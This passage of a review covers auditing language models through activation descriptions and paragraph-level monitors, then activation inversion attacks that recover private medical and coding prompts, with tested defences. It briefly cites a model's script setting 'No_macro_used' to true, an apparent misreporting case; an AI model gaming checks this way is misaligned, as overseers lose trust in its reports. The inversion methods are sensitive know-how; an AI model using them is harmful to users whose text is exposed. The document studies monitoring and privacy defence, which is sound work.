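Averaging activations over windows of 16 tokens means a transcript needs only a sixteenth as many descriptions. But a signal carried by one token makes up only a sixteenth of the average. Recovery of secret words fell steadily as the window grew, because the word is mostly readable at the start of the model's reply. Signs of fabrication are present throughout an invented passage, so they became easier to detect as the window grew, until it extended beyond the passage. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for can't tell which width is best. Training on averaged activations improved the recovery of secret words with wide windows.

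Another way is to choose tokens more carefully. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* collected 4.7 million descriptions from four open models and checked which mentioned the threat under investigation, such as a hidden instruction in a document. It then trained a simple ranking model to predict which tokens would be useful from the structure of the chat, such as whether a token belongs to a user's message or to the formatting just before the reply. This usually worked better than signals computed from the open models' activations, attention or predictions.

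On three of the four datasets, the ranking model found at least one relevant description almost as often as an exhaustive search did, using descriptions of only 5% of positions. On one of those three, choosing positions at random did equally well because most descriptions were relevant. On the fourth dataset, which contains lies spread over whole conversations, the ranking model's success rate was 81% of the exhaustive search's.

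These savings may not carry over to a real audit. Typical transcripts were only 74 to 264 tokens long, and in each dataset the threat appears in a predictable part of the conversation. A relevant description may also be wrong. Requiring three relevant descriptions to guard against invented claims lowered the success rate on the secret-word models from 96% to 57% of the exhaustive rate.

### Warnings before the text exists

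Auditors examine existing transcripts, but Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that ParaScopes could lead to tools that monitor a model before it writes its output. They also suggest that ParaScopes might help reveal the model's original intentions. They leave both uses to future work.

Their experiments show that a decoder can often identify the general subject of the next paragraph at the paragraph break. They don't include harmful text, and they don't measure false alarms, which matter a great deal when harmful paragraphs are rare. Suppose 1 paragraph in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 76% of these but also flags 2% of harmless ones. In 100,000 paragraphs, it would raise 76 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct. (The 76% is how often the trained decoder found a related subject, which is probably optimistic for this purpose, and the other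 figures are invented.)

The warning would also come late, because in the timing experiment with Gemma 2 9B, the next topic only became clearly decodable at the break itself. A monitor would therefore be at most one paragraph ahead. A developer can get the same protection by holding back each paragraph until another model has read it. This adds a short delay, but the monitor then works from the real text instead of a rough forecast. Software can likewise check an agent's commands before running them. An NLA would be a poor substitute for these checks, because one 500-token description is longer than most paragraphs.

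A ParaScope predicts the text a model will write but not the reason for it. Even a perfect ParaScope, applied to Mythos Preview's script, would only have predicted the line that sets "No_macro_used" to true. Early decoding would be more valuable if it revealed intentions that the finished text conceals.

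## Recovering private input text from activations

The tools for auditing and monitoring all need access to a model's activations, and often someone has to store them. If the activations come from real conversations, whoever holds them may be able to recover what the users wrote by inverting them.

### Who holds someone else's activations

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) describe two parties who might recover private text from activations. The first is a partner in split or collaborative inference, where several machines share the work of running a model. For example, a clinic's computer might run the first layers and send the resulting activations to a cloud server, which runs the rest. The text never leaves the clinic, so the arrangement looks private. The second is an outside auditor who receives activations to check a model for errors or misuse.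 The researchers assume that both parties do their work honestly but secretly keep a copy of what they receive.

Stored activations are another source. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) points to search systems that compute and store activations for sensitive documents in advance. Chat services also cache numbers computed from a conversation's activations, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for every reply. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a leaked cache of this kind as an example. A developer who logs activations for monitoring would create a similar store.

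### One vector or one per token

Recovering text is much easier from one vector per token than from one vector for the whole passage. Attention copies information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the first token's vector depends on that token alone. Someone with a copy of the model can try vocabulary entries until one produces the same vector, then keep that token and do the same for the second. For a text of 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most about a million trials. With only the last token's vector, all 20 tokens are unknown, and there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts.

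A partner that runs the later layers in split inference needs the vectors of every token, so it can recover the input text more easily than someone with a log that keeps only one activation per passage. The paragraph decoders read single activations of this kind.

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, give some idea of how hard it is to recover input text from activations. They search for a model's input using its output scores for every vocabulary entry. Anyone with the model's weights and the last layer's vector at the last token can compute these scores. On a very small model with 33 million parameters, the search recovered all random three-token inputs but only 13.6% of ten-token ones. On GPT-2 small, it recovered 0.2% of the ten-token inputs. The method can also use the scores for several output tokens, so it may have had more information than a single vector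 provides.

Recoveries of ordinary language were somewhat longer, up to 17 tokens with repeated attempts. Zhao and colleagues' inverter instead uses a trained decoder. It also works from one activation, but it almost never recovered a patient's name.

### How much text fits in one vector

A rough ceiling comes from counting bits. If a vector has d numbers of b bits each, and a vocabulary has V entries, the vector can specify at most

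L = (d × b) / log₂ V

tokens. At 16 bits per number, one of Llama 3.2 3B's 3,072-number vectors holds 49,152 bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits. Storage alone would therefore allow some 2,900 tokens, or several pages of text. Predictable text takes fewer bits per token, so the limit for ordinary English could be even higher.

This doesn't show that the model uses this capacity. The formula counts all the values a vector could take, including those that no text would produce. Training rewards a model for predicting later tokens, which rarely requires a word-for-word copy of a long passage in a single vector. When prediction requires the exact wording, the model can get it from the vectors of the earlier tokens.

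Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of this room a model can use. For each text, they adjusted one artificial input vector until a model with fixed weights could reproduce the text from it. They required the model to predict more than 99% of the tokens correctly, given the true preceding tokens at each step.

| Model | Longest passage from a book | Longest list of random words |
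|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 tokens | 316 tokens |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 tokens | 460 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 tokens | 792 tokens |

Knowledge of English is little help in predicting random words, so the results for them show that the vector supplied much of the content. On book passages, the 3B model correctly predicted an average of 720 more tokens with the vector than without it, a gain of about a quarter of the ceiling.

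However, Kuratov and colleagues searched for each of these vectors separately instead of getting them from a model reading the text. They showed that a vector exists from which the model can write the passage, but not that reading the passage produces such a vector. They note that systems trained to compress text by reading it typically fit no more than about ten tokens into each vector without loss. Ordinary language models aren't trained to do this, so 1,568 tokens is a poor estimate of what an attacker could recover from one activation.

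### Why two texts almost never share a vector

Nikolaou and colleagues took a different approach. Instead of asking how much text a vector can hold, they asked whether two different texts can produce the same one. If r(s; θ) is the last token's vector for text s in a model with weights θ, their theorem is that, almost surely,

s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for every pair of texts up to the model's maximum length. A function with this property is called injective. The theorem has four main assumptions:

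- The model is a transformer in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, as in the models discussed so far.
- All its components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Common activation functions such as GELU qualify, but rounding doesn't.
- The initial weights are random draws from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

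The proof takes two different texts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one choice of weights for which the two vectors differ, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random initial weights then have zero probability of landing in the set where it is zero, and gradient steps can't move a region with volume into that set. There are only finitely many texts up to the maximum length, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

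"Almost surely" therefore refers to the random choice of weights, not the choice of texts. With probability one, a trained model produces different activations for every text. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two vocabulary entries the same starting vector.

The theorem treats weights and vectors as exact real numbers, but computers round them. At 16 bits per number, the 3,072-number vector has 2⁴⁹¹⁵² possible values. Beyond about 2,900 tokens, there are more possible texts than that, so some texts must share a vector, although nobody may ever find such a pair.

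Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 texts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no pair closer than their collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. At the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.129. They also found no collisions when they added every possible next token to each of the ten texts with the closest vectors, or when they stored the weights with only 4 or 8 bits. These tests cover a tiny fraction of all possible texts, but they suggest that accidental collisions are very unlikely in practice.

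They also built SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a text one token at a time, as described above, using gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It exactly recovered all 100 GPT-2 prompts in a test, some of which were random sequences. Recovering each 20-token prompt took 28 seconds on average, compared with about 65 minutes when the algorithm tried tokens in random order. SipIt needs the model's weights and a vector for every token in the text. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last vector to future work.

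### Why a unique vector is not readable text

The theorem guarantees that only one text fits a vector, but it gives no practical way to find that text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore calls a model invertible only if someone can find an inversion function in practice.

Uniqueness is still a privacy risk when the text is easy to guess. Suppose a clinic uses a standard letter in which only the diagnosis varies, with 500 possible diagnoses. Someone with the weights and the last token's vector could run the model on all 500 versions and find the one that produces the same vector.

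Nikolaou and colleagues also conclude that a probe never fails because the information is missing from the activation. This is correct in the theorem's sense, but in that sense, saying that an activation contains some information is a very weak claim. The vector at a paragraph break would contain every detail of the preceding text, including details the model never uses. It would therefore also contain everything that anyone could predict about the next paragraph from that text. For this reason, the theorem can't replace the decoding experiments.

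### Medical and coding prompts

Dong, Meng and colleagues tested inversion on longer and more sensitive texts, using every token's vector at one layer. Their first type of attack requires the model's weights. It searches for input vectors that would produce the observed activations, then replaces each vector with a nearby vocabulary entry.

In a test on 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens, text was harder to recover from deeper layers of the 32-layer Llama-2-7B. Token F1 combines the share of the prompt's tokens that the attack recovers with the share of the attack's output that is correct. Each result below is for the version of the search designed for that depth.

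| Layer | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 88% |
| 8 | 48% | 83% |
| 16 | 32% | 69% |
| 24 | 27% | 75% |
| 32 | 4% | 56% |

Dong, Meng and colleagues took the 25 longest prompts from each of two medical and two coding datasets and tried to recover them from the activations of Llama-3-8B's middle layer. With the best settings, token F1 was 97% and 98% on the medical sets and 92% and 95% on the coding sets. The attack recovered no prompt perfectly, but many of the errors would not hinder an attacker. In one message about a family dispute, the attack wrote "boyfriend" for "friend" and added some stray symbols, but the whole story was still easy to follow.

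The longest medical prompt had 4,112 tokens, and the attack reached an F1 of 87% on it. By the calculation above, this is more text than one of Llama's vectors could hold, but the attack had 4,112 vectors.

The attack worked better on some models than others. It exactly recovered 64% of the long prompts in one coding set and 50% in the other from the middle layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialised for programming. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5, the figure on the first set was 13%. Dong, Meng and colleagues suspect that a detail of Qwen's attention makes it easier to invert than Llama, but they didn't test this.

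The second type of attack doesn't need the weights. The attacker sends their own texts to the model, collects the activations and trains a separate model to turn them back into text. On Llama-3.3-70B, this reached a token F1 of 91% on mental health questions but only 60% on coding prompts, which were less like the attacker's training texts. Keeping a model's weights secret is therefore only a partial defence. Llama-3.3-70B was also no safer than the smaller models.

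### What noise costs

A clinic could add noise to its activations before sending them. Dong, Meng and colleagues tested this and other defences against the trained attack at the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. They measured the damage to the model with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Defence | Effect on the model | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights with 4 or 8 bits | Slight at most | Almost none |
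| Setting at least 70% of each vector to zero | Close to random guessing | Similarity to the original still above 0.70 |
| Weak noise on the input vectors (0.005 or less) | Negligible | Negligible |
| Moderate noise (0.01) | Accuracy below 40% | Almost none |
| Strong noise (0.05 or more) | Random guessing | Attack fails |

The similarity of 0.70 probably overstates the privacy risk, because elsewhere in the paper, reconstructions of coding prompts with an average similarity of 0.75 had a token F1 of only 29%. The results for moderate noise are more worrying, because the noise greatly reduced the model's accuracy but barely hindered the attacker.

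They also tried differential privacy, which adds enough noise to limit how much any one input can affect what an observer sees. The limit is a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means more protection. With ε at 5,000, the model's accuracy fell only mildly, but the attack worked as well as before, since a factor of e⁵⁰⁰⁰ is too large to provide any meaningful protection. Values of ε low enough to hinder the attack left the model almost useless.

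Even the weakest differential privacy noise tested stopped the search that uses the model's weights from recovering anything meaningful. But a defence has to stop the best available attack, and the noise degraded the trained attack less than it degraded the model itself.

Noise that hides the text from an attacker also obscures it for the later layers, which have to continue from the same vectors. Dong, Meng and colleagues instead recommend protected hardware that hides the computation from the server's operator, since encrypted computation is still too slow. Logged activations are easier to protect because no later layer needs to use them. If a monitor needs only a probe's score, for example, the developer can keep the score and delete the vector.

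### Knowing when recovery has failed

Słowikowski and Majewski show that someone with the model's weights can check a reconstruction without the original text, which an attacker usually doesn't have. Dong, Meng and colleagues had suggested that such a check may be impossible. Słowikowski and Majewski studied GPT-2 small, using the last layer's vectors for ten-token prompts from web pages. Their method recovers the prompt one token at a time. For each position, it searches for an input vector that produces the observed activation, then tests the real tokens nearest to that vector.

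An attacker can check a recovered prompt by running the model on it and comparing the resulting vectors with the observed ones. When the whole prompt was right, the total error stayed around 10⁻¹¹. When a token was wrong, the error jumped at that position and kept growing, because every later vector depends on the earlier tokens. By the end of the prompt, the error was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for successful ones. The attacker would therefore know which recoveries to trust and where the others went wrong.

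The standard version of the method recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly. A slower version recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts by taking more search steps and testing up to 10,000 candidates per token instead of 2,000. Since 10,000 is a fifth of the vocabulary, this is closer to trying every token. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SipIt recovered 100% exactly at 0.65 seconds per token, while the slower version recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. The method's failure check is therefore a more useful contribution than its recovery of text.

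Most failures were on common words and punctuation such as "the", "and" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the vectors for common words lie close together, so a small error leads to the wrong word, whereas those for names, digits and technical terms are further apart. They conclude that sensitive content is the easiest to recover. But their evidence is mainly a count of failures, and a word as common as "the" would rank near the top even if every token were equally likely to fail. Failure rates for each type of word would settle this. SipIt's success on random sequences does show that being unpredictable doesn't protect text such as a password.

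The study covers one small model and very short prompts, and it tests no defences.

### Treating activations as personal data

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a system that stores or transmits activations is in effect handling the user's exact words, and should have the same data protection duties as for the prompts themselves. This is their reading of the law, not a regulator's decision. They contrast it with a 2024 paper from Hamburg's data protection commissioner, which argued that a model's parameters are not personal data. That argument was about training texts, which the parameters reflect only indirectly, not activations computed from a user's prompt. Słowikowski and Majewski similarly recommend treating last-layer activations as just as sensitive as the original text.

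The experiments strongly support treating activations as private text when the vectors for every token are available. Attackers have recovered long medical messages almost completely from a model's middle layers, in some cases without access to its weights. If a service deletes a conversation but keeps these vectors, it hasn't really deleted the conversation. The vectors should have the same limits on access and storage time as the text, and sending them to a partner should count as sending the text.

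The evidence that text can be recovered is weaker when there is only a single vector per passage. Nobody in these studies recovered a long text exactly from one ordinary activation. But someone with a single vector can learn the subject of the passage, as the paragraph decoders show, and can confirm a guess about its wording. Recovery methods may also improve while the vectors are stored. It is sensible to treat single vectors as personal data too, although the immediate risk is smaller.

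### The misuse statement in the 2024 paper

In an appendix on social impact, Pochinkov and colleagues list possible misuses of research into how language models work. People could use it to attack models, get around safeguards, write more convincing disinformation, create fake profiles or improve surveillance tools. They might also reverse-engineer confidential models. The precautions Pochinkov and colleagues suggest include restricting access to sensitive findings and monitoring how people use models.

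Most of these risks concern interpretability in general, and the transplant results give them little support. The method needs full access to the model's activations at every layer, so it doesn't help an attacker copy a model whose internals they can't already access. It also changes only what the model writes about, which anyone can do more easily with a prompt. The experiment doesn't test safeguards or how persuasive the text is.

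Surveillance is the most plausible item on the list. The user's prompt named the second topic, so a successful transplant is a weak inversion attack that recovers part of the request from one token's vectors. But it would be a poor surveillance tool because it can produce fluent text on the wrong topic, as it did for astrophysics.

The statement doesn't mention the recovery of private input text, although later work provides much better evidence for that risk than for any the statement lists. Its claims about benefits, such as better detection of harmful outputs, also go beyond the results. The paper warns that its methods aren't suited to explaining sensitive or high-stakes models.
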